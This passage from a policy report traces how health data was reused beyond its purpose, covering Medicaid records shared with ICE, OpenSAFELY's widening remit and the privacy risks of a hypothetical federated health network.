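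On 26 March the states asked the judge to enforce his order and let them demand internal documents. Just before they filed, the government offered to delete everything ICE had received since December. In April it admitted that both transfers went beyond what the court had allowed. At a hearing on 30 April, Chhabria warned that the government would lose all use of the data unless it was "sufficiently careful". The government agreed that day to pause its use of the 22 states' data (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). In late May the judge stopped all sharing of the suing states' data, and its use for immigration enforcement, until he had clarified the order (Kozminski, 2026, *Administration Update*).

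The order relied on the two departments to sort people by immigration status and to report their own mistakes. Unlike COVIDSafe, the arrangement had no outside auditor. The order still did some good. The lawsuit brought the transfers to light, and there is no sign that CMS sent ICE medical records after December. But the states spent almost three months asking questions between the first breach and their motion.

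### Copies in a chat

In February and March the government had also assured the states that the data were "segregated", meaning that ICE had kept them out of the databases its officers use. That was the only technical separation, and it was weak. Nothing stopped an employee from copying the January file, and according to the senators' letter, ICE had already begun converting it into a format its enforcement systems could use.

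On 9 June, about two weeks after the judge stopped all sharing, CMS sent ICE the January file again. The government said CMS did this by accident while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) describes what came out in court in July. Alberto Briseno, a section chief at ICE, first declared that staff had deleted the new copy and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later, ICE searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the January dataset. Briseno said he knew of no other copies, but that the searches had "highlighted technological difficulties" in promising that ICE had found every version.

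On 16 July the states told the court that ICE had passed the January dataset to Palantir. The company runs ELITE, an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of non-citizens who may be subject to deportation. When the states asked how officials had made sure that contractors deleted the data, the government answered that staff had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and then deleted it from the chat. The government also produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir said it had deleted the dataset on government instructions, and that its customers control their own data.

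It is not known whether anyone loaded the file into ELITE. The government's assurances in February and March may have been literally true, because a file in a chat is not in an enforcement database, but they were of little use to patients. Keeping the data separate would have protected patients better if ICE staff could only have queried it on a system that recorded each query and did not allow downloads. Singapore and Norway could delete their tracing data because it was held in known systems, whereas a spreadsheet can be copied to any laptop.

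The senators asked Homeland Security in August whether it had arrested or investigated anyone whose data it had wrongly received, whether it had disciplined any staff, and whether it could identify every transfer since June 2025. In a separate lawsuit filed in April, the National Health Law Program (2026) alleges that the agencies have never disclosed the full scope of what they shared.

### Who is "lawfully residing"?

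By July the government was asking Chhabria to let ICE receive more data, covering potentially every immigrant without permanent status, including people with valid temporary visas. The states answered that ICE should not get more Medicaid records when it could not find the ones it already had.

At a hearing on 3 September, Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have the data of people with valid, unexpired visas. According to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*, he was also sceptical about ICE having the data of two other groups: people who came as children and are protected from deportation under the DACA programme, and holders of Temporary Protected Status, which the government grants to people from countries in crisis. "I don't understand the magic of permanently in that context," he said. "They are here lawfully." Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE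 Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he remained unsure about DACA and told the two sides to agree on the injunction's scope.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of an agreement or a final judgment. Chhabria has already held that ICE may obtain the addresses of Medicaid patients who are in the country unlawfully. The remaining dispute is about other patients and whether the government can tell the two groups apart.

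### Effects on patients

There is evidence that the transfers frightened people, but little that measures how much. In July 2025, several healthcare providers and Medicaid officials from four states gave the court written statements describing fear among immigrants, people leaving Medicaid, and falling use of emergency and preventive care. The judge accepted these statements as evidence of likely harm. However, the statements came from parties to the lawsuit or organisations with money at stake. They also can't show a lasting effect, because they were made only about a month after the sharing began.

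The senators also cite a 2025 survey of immigrants that KFF, a health-policy research organisation, conducted with the *New York Times*. About half of immigrant adults worried that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration authorities. About one in seven said that they or a relative had avoided medical care because of immigration-related fears. The answers were self-reported and concerned fear of immigration enforcement in general, so they cannot be used to separate the effect of the Medicaid transfers from that of arrests and raids.

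A better study would track enrolment over time among people who remained eligible, such as the 5.9 million citizen children who live with a non-citizen relative, and compare them with similar children who do not. Overall enrolment figures will soon be hard to interpret because a 2025 law ends Medicaid eligibility for many lawfully present immigrants from October 2026.

Challengers can lose in court when they lack good measurements of harm. In September 2026 a New York judge declined to block a separate HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies, because the nonprofits challenging it had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

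## England: OpenSAFELY, from COVID-19 research to wider use

Researchers in England have used OpenSAFELY to study the health records of most of the population since 2020. The platform runs their code in the data centres where the records are already stored, so they never receive the records as files. American health officials lost control of Medicaid records by sending such files to another agency. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY with several partners early in the pandemic. NHS England, the national body that oversees the health service, is legally responsible for the platform. The government at first allowed only COVID-19 work on it, then opened it to other research in 2025.

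### From dummy data to a published table

English general practitioners (GPs) keep a record of each patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. The two largest suppliers of GP record systems, TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), host these records in their own data centres, where OpenSAFELY runs.

One King's College London project on the platform examines how many people were newly diagnosed with long-term conditions before and after the pandemic began. According to OpenSAFELY's technical guide, a team doing this kind of study first lists the medical codes that count as a diagnosis. It then writes one program to extract data such as each patient's age and date of diagnosis, and another to turn those data into tables. The team tests both programs on dummy data, which have the same structure as the real records but random contents. Once the code runs without errors, the platform sends it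 to the data centre and runs it on the real records.

The suppliers first remove names, addresses and dates of birth from the data. The platform's developers do not rely on this, because someone who could browse the records could find a celebrity's record by searching for facts already in the news. Researchers therefore never see individual records, only the tables, graphs and error logs that their analyses produce, which they view in a secure tool.

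The team must request the release of any table it wants to take out. At least two trained checkers look for anything that might identify a person, such as a count of one patient with a rare disease in a small area. They can approve each file, ask for changes or reject it, and the platform releases it only if both approve. In the COVID-19 service, OpenSAFELY's *Policies for researchers* also forbid the release of anything that could identify a GP practice or a local authority.

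Anyone can follow this work on OpenSAFELY's public *Event log*, which lists the institution, project, researcher's name, time and outcome for each run. For example, a run that the King's team started at 06:56 on 8 September 2025 completed all three of its jobs, while another run the next morning failed. The platform also publishes the code, although a team can keep it private during the analysis for up to 12 months after first running it on real data. The *Event log* does not link to finished papers, but the King's project probably led to *Time trends in newly recorded diagnoses of 19 long term conditions*.

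The platform's first major study used 17 million records and provided early evidence on who was most at risk of dying from COVID-19, according to the University of Oxford. A later study, *Changes in medication safety indicators in England throughout the covid-19 pandemic*, covered 57 million patients. By spring 2026 analysts at 30 organisations had used the platform for more than 200 projects and produced over 100 published outputs (OpenSAFELY, 2026). But in January 2026 researchers could not use the records that Optum hosts, because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding. Patients whose practices use other suppliers are not included.

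OpenSAFELY is federated in the sense that code is sent to two separate data centres and only totals come out. A system that holds identifiable data on a central platform can also be called federated, so readers cannot tell from the name of the NHS Federated Data Platform, a separate system, where its data are held.

### COVID-19 purposes, broadly defined

OpenSAFELY's legal basis was at first an emergency measure. In March 2020 the health secretary began issuing notices that set aside the usual duty of confidentiality for work on COVID-19. The general notice expired on 30 June 2022, after several extensions (NHS Digital's *Control of patient information (COPI) notice*). OpenSAFELY continued under notices of its own, and by March 2023 was the only remaining user of the emergency powers.

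The last notice, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Notice under Regulation 3(4) of the Health Service (Control of Patient Information)* (2023), required NHS England and GP practices to use the data solely for a "COVID-19 purpose". But its definition of that phrase "includes but is not limited to" a long list, which covers fitness to work and the pandemic's indirect effects on access to care.

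On 1 July 2023 NHS England moved the platform to a longer-lasting legal basis, the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020, with an annual review (NHS England's *OpenSAFELY COVID-19 Service* (2023)). Patients can register a "Type 1" opt-out with their GP to stop their records being used for anything beyond their own care. According to OpenSAFELY's *Projects*, the emergency powers had allowed the first 155 projects to ignore these opt-outs. After the change, new projects had to respect them, but 97 that were under way could finish on the old terms.

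The purpose was still COVID-19 research, but the link was not always obvious. Later entries on the same list include an evaluation, covering 2017 to 2026, of Pharmacy First, a scheme under which pharmacists treat common illnesses. Others concern the burden of neurodegenerative disease and how migration is coded in GP records. NHS England reviewed each project for its relevance to the pandemic, and some may have had a good reason for inclusion that their titles don't show. Even so, "COVID-19 research" had come to include a good deal of ordinary health research before the rules changed.

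### The 2025 directions

In September 2023 the Joint GP IT Committee (2023), which represents the British Medical Association (BMA, the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), wrote to NHS England in support of research beyond COVID-19, on condition that GP practices kept legal control of the detailed records, a group of doctors reviewed every application, and only anonymous totals left the platform, except for patients who had agreed to take part in a particular study. The committee also anticipated a later extension to patients' direct care and to commissioning (planning and buying health services).

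The Bennett Institute's *The future of OpenSAFELY* (2023) records that NHS England and the government announced the plan that November. They hoped to admit new researchers in 2024, but legal requirements delayed this. NHS England told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that a planned study of talking therapies could not start until new legal directions were in place.

The health secretary issued those directions in June 2025 under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which lets the health secretary order NHS England to set up information systems. *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* (Gray, 2025) lists four permitted purposes: research, clinical audit, service evaluation and health surveillance, which here means studying the health of the population. Policy, planning, commissioning and public health projects need case-by-case agreement from the health department,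 NHS England and the two doctors' bodies. The permitted purposes do not include direct care, policing or immigration enforcement. The directions lapse on 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary extends them.

GP practices whose systems TPP or Optum supplies must take part, but they also have to activate the service, and more than 80% had agreed to do so by January 2026 (OpenSAFELY, 2026). Patients can still use the Type 1 opt-out. The National Data Opt-Out, which covers research and planning across the health service, does not normally apply. According to NHS England's *NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service pilot*, this is because NHS England is legally obliged to run the service and researchers receive only anonymous totals. A patient who registered only the national opt-out might be surprised that it does not normally apply, particularly as the data include religion and sexual orientation.

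Applications opened in February 2026, at £25,000 per project, and the Bennett Institute promised decisions by the end of May (*OpenSAFELY news*, 2026). The doctors' review group was still working through them in August, and supported four on 11 August (NHS England, *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)*, 2026). Three of the four came from universities and concerned a bowel cancer test, blood-thinning drugs for people with kidney disease, and vaccines.

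The fourth came from Camden, a London council that wants a set of shared health indicators for local authorities, with an emphasis on end-of-life care. The doctors welcomed it as a way for councils to "inform policy decisions", but it is classed on the form as health surveillance. The policy and planning category would also have required the health department's agreement. The choice may be defensible, since the two categories overlap, and BMA and RCGP representatives did review the application. But the extra agreement will protect little if officials can choose the category with fewer checks. It is also unclear whether the council could get figures for its own area, which the COVID-19 service's rules forbid.

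### Was this function creep?

In 2020, people were told that OpenSAFELY was for COVID-19 research, but it now supports research on any health topic. Whether this change of purpose is function creep depends on who approved it and when.

The timing is a strong argument against calling it function creep. The public announcement came 19 months before the directions, and NHS England waited for the directions before allowing non-COVID projects. The health secretary could have refused. In practice the doctors' bodies could probably have stopped it too, because care.data, an earlier national scheme for sharing patient data, collapsed after a backlash from health professionals and the public.

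In spring 2021, three citizens' juries of about 18 people each spent eight days hearing evidence about three pandemic data projects. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* reports that 87% of jurors wanted OpenSAFELY to continue for as long as it was valuable, potentially for uses beyond COVID-19. Support was lower, at 58%, for continuing another of the projects, the NHS COVID-19 Data Store and Platform.

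The best argument on the other side also comes from the juries. Only 6% of jurors wanted the minister or organisation in charge of a project to decide its future, and most preferred an independent body of experts and lay people. The health secretary made the decision in 2025 by direction, which does not need a vote in parliament. Laverty, Jones and colleagues observed the juries and reported in *The power and promise of transparency* (2024) that most jurors had not known they could opt out. Some expected the emergency to become permanent, and one said the government "can decide the pandemic is never over".

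That juror was partly right, because access that began under emergency powers has continued in other forms. But the government ended the emergency basis for access, restored the Type 1 opt-out and then openly authorised wider research. The 2025 extension was therefore not function creep, although approval by parliament or an independent body would have been more convincing than approval by the minister responsible.

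The earlier stretching of the term "COVID-19 research" is harder to defend. If Pharmacy First had little to do with the pandemic, evaluating it under the COVID-19 rules was mild function creep, because no one had openly decided to allow it. The harm was small because only totals could leave the platform. NHS England could also argue that the pandemic had affected nearly every health service.

The developers are also applying the software to other kinds of data. A pilot holds data from ten English schools, and an American team has tested the tools on health data there. OpenSAFELY (2025) mentions an outline design for a version suited to artificial intelligence, which had no obvious source of British funding. These projects reuse the code but not the patients' records, so they do not expand the permitted uses of those records.

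### What a log adds to a promise

Outsiders can't easily check a promise about data, and even a sincere promise can turn out to be wrong, as Singapore's did. If Western Australia's health department had published a log of every release of SafeWA records, anyone could have asked why police were listed in it in December 2020, six months before the news came out.

The doubts about Pharmacy First and migration coding arise only because OpenSAFELY's log of projects is public. A log is also harder to abandon quietly than a promise, since readers would notice if the entries stopped.

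However, the log covers only what people do through OpenSAFELY. GP practices and their suppliers use the same records every day for patient care, and a detective with a court order for one patient's record would go to the practice and leave no entry in the log. The Bennett Institute also develops the platform, so outsiders have to trust that the log is complete, although they can inspect the software.

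Logging a request does not stop it either. Laverty and colleagues review work by researchers who warn that publishing records can leave people with a mass of complex information and no power to act on it. By June 2026 the request numbers in OpenSAFELY's *Logs* had passed 26,300, and few patients will ever read an entry. Scrutiny by informed critics helps. The privacy campaign group medConfidential has a seat on the platform's oversight group, and the doctors' review group can object to a project before it starts.

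Nobody seems to have measured whether the log deters misuse. No researcher is known to have misused the platform, but researchers have little opportunity to do so, because they never see individual records and checkers examine the outputs. The platform's design probably prevents more misuse than the log does. The log is mainly useful because it lets outsiders see a change of purpose while they can still object.

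A federated health network could publish a similar log of every task its coordinator sends to people's devices, including any task that trains a model across them. It would need to publish each task's code before the devices ran it, because a 12-month delay would be far too long for a network that could send a new task to millions of phones overnight.

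## How a federated health network works and how it could be turned to other uses

OpenSAFELY relies on trained staff to check what leaves its two data centres. A federated health network would also send code to millions of phones and watches, too many for staff to check the results. Encryption and random noise would have to replace those checks, so it matters who controls their settings.

### One week in one district

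Suppose Paul, the diner from the restaurant, joins a network that the national public health agency coordinates. His watch measures his skin temperature and resting heart rate while he sleeps and passes the readings to his phone. Every Monday the phone compares the past week with the previous month. It produces a 1 if both readings were well above his usual levels on at least two nights, and a 0 otherwise. The local hospital's server counts positive flu tests among patients from the same district. The agency then adds up the results. If 1,200 of the district's 40,000 participating phones produced a 1, compared with 500 the week before, and positive tests rose too, an outbreak has probably begun.

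Paul's answer of 1 is weak evidence that he is ill, since hard exercise or a few drinks could also have caused it. Such false alarms happen every week, so they hardly affect the comparison between weeks, but they would matter a great deal if someone acted on Paul's answer alone.

Engineers call this kind of counting federated analytics. In federated learning, the devices also train a shared model, perhaps one that estimates from a week of readings how likely the wearer is to have flu. Liu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Cross-Regional Epidemic Forecasting with Asynchronous Outbreaks*, describe the usual cycle. The coordinator sends every device a copy of the model. Each device adjusts its copy using its own data and returns it, and the coordinator merges the copies into a new model and sends that out. The standard way of merging them, federated averaging, gives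 more weight to devices with more data:

w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (nₖ/n) × wₖ

w₁ stands for the model parameters that the first device returns, n₁ for the number of examples it trained on, and n for the total number of examples on all k devices. Suppose the model had a single parameter. If Ines's phone trained on 20 nights and returned 0.50, and Paul's trained on 60 nights and returned 0.70, the new value would be (20 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.70) / 80 = 0.65.

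### Adding up answers that nobody can read

The agency needs the district's total but not Paul's answer. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives it only the total. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes a version the companies built so that health authorities could count, for example, the exposure warnings phones had shown. The system covered only users who had agreed to take part.

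Each phone splits its answer into two numbers that look random and sends one to a server run by the health authority and the other to a server run by an independent helper. The servers count as if on a clock with 97 hours, so 98 is the same as 1 (the real system uses a much larger number). Paul's answer is 1, so his phone picks a random number, say 60, for the helper and sends 38 to the authority, because 60 + 38 = 98. Ines's answer is 0, so her phone sends 15 to the helper and 82 to the authority, which add up to 97, or 0. The helper adds its two numbers and gets 75. The authority adds 38 and 82 and gets 120, which is 23 on this clock. The servers combine their sums only after this step, and 75 + 23 = 98, or 1. One of the two phones sent a 1, and neither server can tell which.

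Each phone also attaches a mathematical proof that its hidden answer is either 0 or 1, so a hacked phone can't add 500 false fevers. Before the numbers reach the two servers, Apple or Google checks that they came from a genuine phone and removes the phone's internet address. The companies can't read the numbers, because the phone has encrypted each one for the server that will receive it.

The protection fails if the two servers pool their data, so, as with Luca's two keys, it depends on a second party that is able and willing to refuse. Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, describes how ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt security certificates, ran the American system with partners including the National Cancer Institute. They put the two servers on different companies' clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that nobody could reassemble the answers. This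 complicated the setup, and Geoghegan warns that each extra account and permission could leave a security hole.

### Noise and the privacy budget

Secure aggregation hides the individual answers but not the total. If Paul owned the only participating phone in a village, the village total would be his answer. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

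Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any result. At ε = 0.1 the chance can change by about 11%, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of nearly 3,000, which is hardly a limit at all. The small number δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions.

For a count, the noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the most one person can change the result, divided by ε. Paul can change a count by at most 1, so noise of scale 1 gives ε = 1. This noise typically changes the district's total of 1,200 by one or two.

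Training a model takes more noise. Kerkouche, Zunker and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics*, simulated a network of Germany's 400 counties that forecast COVID-19 cases a week ahead. The method treated each county's update as a vector and shortened any longer than 0.5 to that length, so that no county could dominate. The server averaged the updates and added noise proportional to that limit divided by the number of counties taking part. With ε below 0.5, the forecasts were unusable. With ε = 2, they explained 94% of the variation in cases in November 2020, compared with 95% for a model without noise.

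The pressure to reduce the noise would be greatest for local outbreaks. Kerkouche and colleagues also tried their method on invented data for 10,786 smaller communities, but the forecasts did not get worse as the noise increased. They suspected a problem with the data and concluded that they needed real local figures. It is therefore unclear whether a small town can have both useful forecasts and strong privacy.

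The noise also has to cover everything the network holds about a person. If Paul took a flu test, the network would hold data from both his phone and his patient record, and noise that hides his phone's answer would not hide the test.

### What runs today

Google Health has already used phones in this way for a respiratory study. Each participant's phone kept their survey answers and location history, computed results from them, and sent encrypted summaries to be combined with those from other phones. Google said researchers could use the study to examine how the number of trips people made related to the spread of COVID-19.

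Forecasting is less advanced. Liu and colleagues trained a model on servers in Lisbon, Macau and Guangzhou, and its forecasts were about as accurate as those of a model trained on all the data in one place. But they used only published case counts, so the test involved no private data. For wearables, *Federated Learning over Human-Body Communication for On-Body Edge Intelligence* (Khan, 2026) proposes that sensors on the wrist, chest and ankle send updates to a hub such as a phone, which could then join a wider network. The paper offers a design and a plan for simulating it. None of these projects connects wearables, phones and hospital servers.

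The largest deployments are in Google's keyboard, Gboard, and the newest version no longer keeps the training data on the phone. Under the old design, phones trained the model and sent back updates. Over 38 days, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese-language model, because most of the others got no task or could not finish it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. Phones encrypt their training data and upload them once, and Google's servers train the model inside hardware that is supposed to keep even Google from reading the data. Google collected 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model in about six days. An English model trained this way matched the one already in use on measures such as typing speed, with a third of the privacy budget.

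A health agency would want these improvements too, but in this design data do leave the phone. Google still calls it federated learning, under a definition it revised in 2024 to emphasise people's control over their data instead of where the computing happens. A health network could make the same change without altering its name or stated purpose.

### Letting outsiders check the code

Google's answer is that outsiders can check what its servers do, as *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains. Google publishes the code of the programs that may process an upload. A policy lists those programs, the values of ε and δ, and how often the programs may use each upload. Google records the policy in a public log, and Paul's phone checks that it is there before encrypting his data and attaching the policy.

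A separate program, the key service, holds the decryption keys. When a server program requests a key, the chip it runs on takes a fingerprint of the program and signs a report containing it, a process called attestation. The key service releases the key only if the fingerprint matches one in the policy and the programs haven't already used the upload as often as the policy allows. This goes further than OpenSAFELY's log, because a program whose fingerprint isn't in the policy can't read the data at all.

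The scheme lets outsiders verify that results are anonymous, but not what they are for. The policy omits the calculation that the servers run on each person's data before adding everything up, and any language model prompt used in it, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever they are. An outsider could therefore confirm that the agency receives only noisy totals without learning whether they count fevers or people who were awake at three in the morning. A health network would also need to publish the calculations and prompts so that outsiders could see what it was measuring.

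Deletion is also uncertain. The keys expire after a set time, but the key service has no reliable clock of its own, so outsiders can't verify that it enforces the limit.

Encryption also leaves some information exposed. Bell-Clark and colleagues at Google found that an encrypted message between two servers was 190 bytes long if the last person added belonged to a group already in the count, and 217 bytes if that person was the first in a new group. An insider who controlled the other participants could work out that person's group from the message's length. Google now pads these messages with a random number of bytes. The paper also proposes a fix for a similar leak through memory use and lists four other kinds of leak that need more research.

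The chips are a bigger worry. Google's system runs on AMD and Intel processors, and researchers have recently forged attestation reports on both:

- In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, presented a device with $159 worth of parts that fits onto a server's memory and makes the processor read old data as if they were new. On Intel servers, a program with a backdoor could then pass as a trusted one. An attacker needs one short visit to the machine, and their list of ways to get it includes access that police or a government compel.
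- In November 2026, a team at ETH Zurich published an attack on AMD processors that needs no tampering with the memory. XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls it "software-only". The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attacker needs control of the server's lowest layers of software, which the server's operator has anyway. The team read a protected program's memory in all 1,000 attempts. AMD planned to send server makers the last part of the fix in December.

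These were laboratory demonstrations, but they are not isolated. A year earlier, Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) described a three-minute attack that defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers. Attestation can also mislead without any forgery. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could redirect a connection to a compromised machine after the user's device had checked a genuine one. The flaw affects Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately.

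Chipmakers will fix many of these faults, and the hardware still makes casual snooping much harder. But it protects least against the operator of the servers, whom a government could pressure. Secret sharing between two independent organisations is therefore safer for weekly district counts, because readings stay on the phones and breaking into one server yields only meaningless numbers. Hardware protection makes more sense for training models that are too large for a phone.

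### Six routes to other uses

The table lists the six main ways people could turn the network to other uses. For each, it gives the main protection, who could switch it off, and the closest parallel among the pandemic systems and the Medicaid transfers.

| Route | Main protection | Who could switch it off | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing a device or its logs | Phone encryption and early deletion | The owner, under legal pressure, or the maker of the software | Singapore's orders for phones and tokens |
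| Sending a new task to the same devices | A fixed list of tasks and the owner's consent to each | The coordinator, with the maker of the phone software | Israel's phone tracking |
| Shrinking the group to one person | Noise with a limit on the total budget | The coordinator | Hoepman's rigged exposure notification app, a hypothetical case |
| Inferring data from model updates | Secure aggregation and noise | The two aggregation servers together, or the coordinator if it runs both | The identifiers in Android's system log |
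| Adding alerts that name individuals | Having no output about individuals | The coordinator, with the maker of the phone software | China's red codes |
| Linking results to other databases | Keeping no register of participants | Whoever admits people to the network | The transfer of Medicaid records |

### Seizing the device

Secure aggregation and noise protect only the data that leaves the phone. Detectives who unlock Paul's phone could still read his nightly heart rates and perhaps show that he was awake when he claimed to be asleep. Exposure notification deleted its data after 14 days, but a phone that compares this week with the previous month needs about five weeks of readings. The network's software can delete older readings, and it can delete its answers after sending them. It can't stop Paul from keeping years of data in a separate fitness app, which police could already get without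 the network.

### Sending a new task

Phones in a federated network run whatever tasks the coordinator sends, within the limits of their software. Google's older method supported both Gboard's typing predictions and the respiratory study, and its new servers can run any program written in Python, a general-purpose programming language. This flexibility is useful in an epidemic, when the agency may need to ask about a newly reported symptom. It would also let an interior ministry ask how many phones in a city square had recorded a racing heart during a demonstration.

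The policy attached to each upload gives partial protection. A program written next year can't read data that Paul's phone uploaded this year under an older policy. But the coordinator can publish a new policy and request fresh data from the same phones, and Paul's phone still holds his readings from the past month. Like the Shin Bet's phone tracking, the network would keep its capability after its first purpose had ended.

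The phone's software could accept only tasks from a built-in list, so that adding one would require an update, and it could require Paul's approval before running a new kind of task. The software's maker could remove both limits in an update. Geoghegan mentions that engineers testing the exposure notification statistics made versions of the phone software with differential privacy switched off, because random noise made the test results unpredictable. They had a good reason, but engineers could also disable such a protection in the version everyone uses. To catch such a change, independent researchers would have to compare each update with the published code.

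### Shrinking the group

The coordinator could narrow a count by street, age and model of watch until it covers only Paul. A rule against publishing results for small groups would block that count, but the coordinator could still work out Paul's result by requesting counts for two large groups that differ only by him and subtracting one from the other.

Suppose the agency asks how many phones in Paul's district produced a 1, and the answer is 1,200. It then asks again, leaving out people of Paul's age with his model of watch, a description that fits only him, and the answer is 1,199. The agency can tell from the difference that Paul's phone produced a 1, even though each count covers about 40,000 people.

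Laplace noise of scale 1 on each count hides this. The variance of Laplace noise is twice the square of its scale, so each count has a variance of 2 and the difference between them has a variance of 4. Its standard deviation of 2 is too large to tell a true difference of 1 from 0. But if the agency can repeat both questions 100 times with fresh noise, it can average the 100 differences, which cuts the standard deviation by a factor of √100, to 0.2. If it then concludes that Paul's phone produced a 1 whenever the average is above one half, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

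The safeguard is therefore a limit on the total privacy budget, the sum of the ε values for all the questions that use a person's data. In the simplest accounting, 100 counts at ε = 1 add up to a total ε of 100, which leaves Paul with no meaningful protection. If the agency had to fit all 200 counts into a total budget of 1, each would need noise of scale 200. The averaged difference would then have a standard deviation of 40, so repeating the questions would not help the agency.

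The coordinator sets this limit. In Google's system it can't secretly exceed the published budget as long as the hardware is secure, because the key service stops releasing keys. But it can publish a larger budget for the next round of uploads. In the version that Cheu and colleagues describe, the budget applies to each upload, not each person. If Paul's phone uploaded data every week at ε = 1, the total for a year would be 52. The phone could track its own yearly total and stop responding when the budget ran out, so that the software maker controlled the limit instead of the coordinator. An agency that wanted weekly figures all year would then have to accept noisier ones.

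Small districts are a problem even without repeated questions if the noise comes only from the phones. Apple and Google's system made each phone reverse an answer with a probability of 1/(e⁸ + 1), or about once in 3,000 answers. That gives almost no protection by itself, but the protection improves when many answers are combined into one total. Allowing for exceptions with a probability of one in a million, the companies calculated an ε of at most 0.23 for a million phones and 1.02 for 100,000. For 10,000 phones, they could guarantee only an ε of 8. Splitting a national total into small districts would have removed most of the protection unless someone added more noise.

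A dishonest coordinator could also fill a group with simulated phones. If 999 of the 1,000 phones are fakes that always answer 0, the total is Paul's answer. A minimum group size does not help, because the fakes count towards it. Cheu and colleagues consider such a rule suitable only where people trust the operator. Noise works in either case because it does not depend on how many other participants are real.

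### Inferring data from model updates

An update to a model can reveal the data behind it. Suppose Paul's phone adjusts a simple model using a single night's data, when his temperature was 1.2 degrees above normal and his heart rate was 9 beats per minute above normal. The model has a constant and a weight for each reading. In the usual training method, the constant changes in proportion to the model's error, and each weight changes in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's reading. If the constant changes by 0.05, the temperature weight changes by 0.06 and the heart-rate weight by 0.45. Anyone who sees the update can divide each weight's change by 0.05 and recover 1.2 and 9 exactly.

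Real updates combine many nights of data and come from larger models, which makes it harder but not impossible to reconstruct the data from them. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, review experiments in which attackers reconstructed training images and text from updates. Secure aggregation blocks this attack by hiding each update, and noise limits what someone can learn from the finished model.

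Hiding the updates prevents the coordinator from inspecting them for sabotage, as Sen and Dasgupta also point out. Someone with enough hacked phones might therefore train the model to miss an outbreak or report one that did not exist. For simple answers, the proof that each one is 0 or 1 solves much of this problem. No comparably simple proof exists for a large model, and a coordinator could cite sabotage as a legitimate-sounding reason to look at individual updates. Google's new design avoids the problem, but only by having phones upload their data instead of updates.

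### Alerts that name individuals

A model the network trained to forecast outbreaks could also assess an individual person. *HantaWatch* (Nanayakkara and Pokhrel, 2026) describes a federated system for hantaviruses, which people catch from rodents. Laboratories train a shared model without pooling their genetic sequences, and the model then scores each new sequence for risk and ranks it for expert review. The system exists only as an experiment, which included tests with four simulated laboratories. Ranking individual records makes sense there because experts have little time and the records concern viruses.

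If Paul's phone ran a similar model on his readings, it could send his name and score to a clinic. Secure aggregation would not prevent this, because the message would not be part of a total. Differential privacy would prevent it, because it keeps a result nearly the same whatever Paul's data are, which would make an alert about him useless. A network that released only noisy results would therefore need a separate channel for alerts, and outsiders could notice that channel in the published code.

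Paul could still benefit from a warning that appeared only on his own screen, as exposure notifications did. This would be safe as long as nobody could make him show it, as guards in China made people show their health codes.

### Linking results to other databases

Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever else an analyst knows, so the agency would learn little more about Paul by combining the noisy totals with tax or police records. The rest of the network's data has no such protection. The hospital server holds test results under patients' names. Each upload arrives with the sender's internet address unless someone removes it, as Apple and Google did. The coordinator may also have a register of participants with their home addresses, the same details immigration officers sought from Medicaid. The network could do without this register by checking that each phone is genuine without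 recording who owns it.

Neighbourhoods have less protection than individuals. If one district reports far more fevers than the rest, police could compare the totals with a map of where migrants live and set up checkpoints in that district. No value of the privacy parameter ε prevents this without making the totals useless to the health agency.

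## The law that would bind a federated health network

A law could protect neighbourhoods in ways that adding noise to the data cannot. The European Union has passed a law that partly does this, but it does not yet apply. The United States has nothing comparable, and its main health-privacy rule covers hospitals but not companies that sell smartwatches. Neither has a statute written for a federated health network, so the network's coordinator would have to rely on general laws.

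### Purpose limitation and the police

Under the GDPR, purpose limitation would stop the coordinator from, for example, passing fever readings to an insurer without consent or a new law. Article 9 also bans using health data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception. Others cover public health work and substantial public interest, but both require a law with safeguards for the people concerned.

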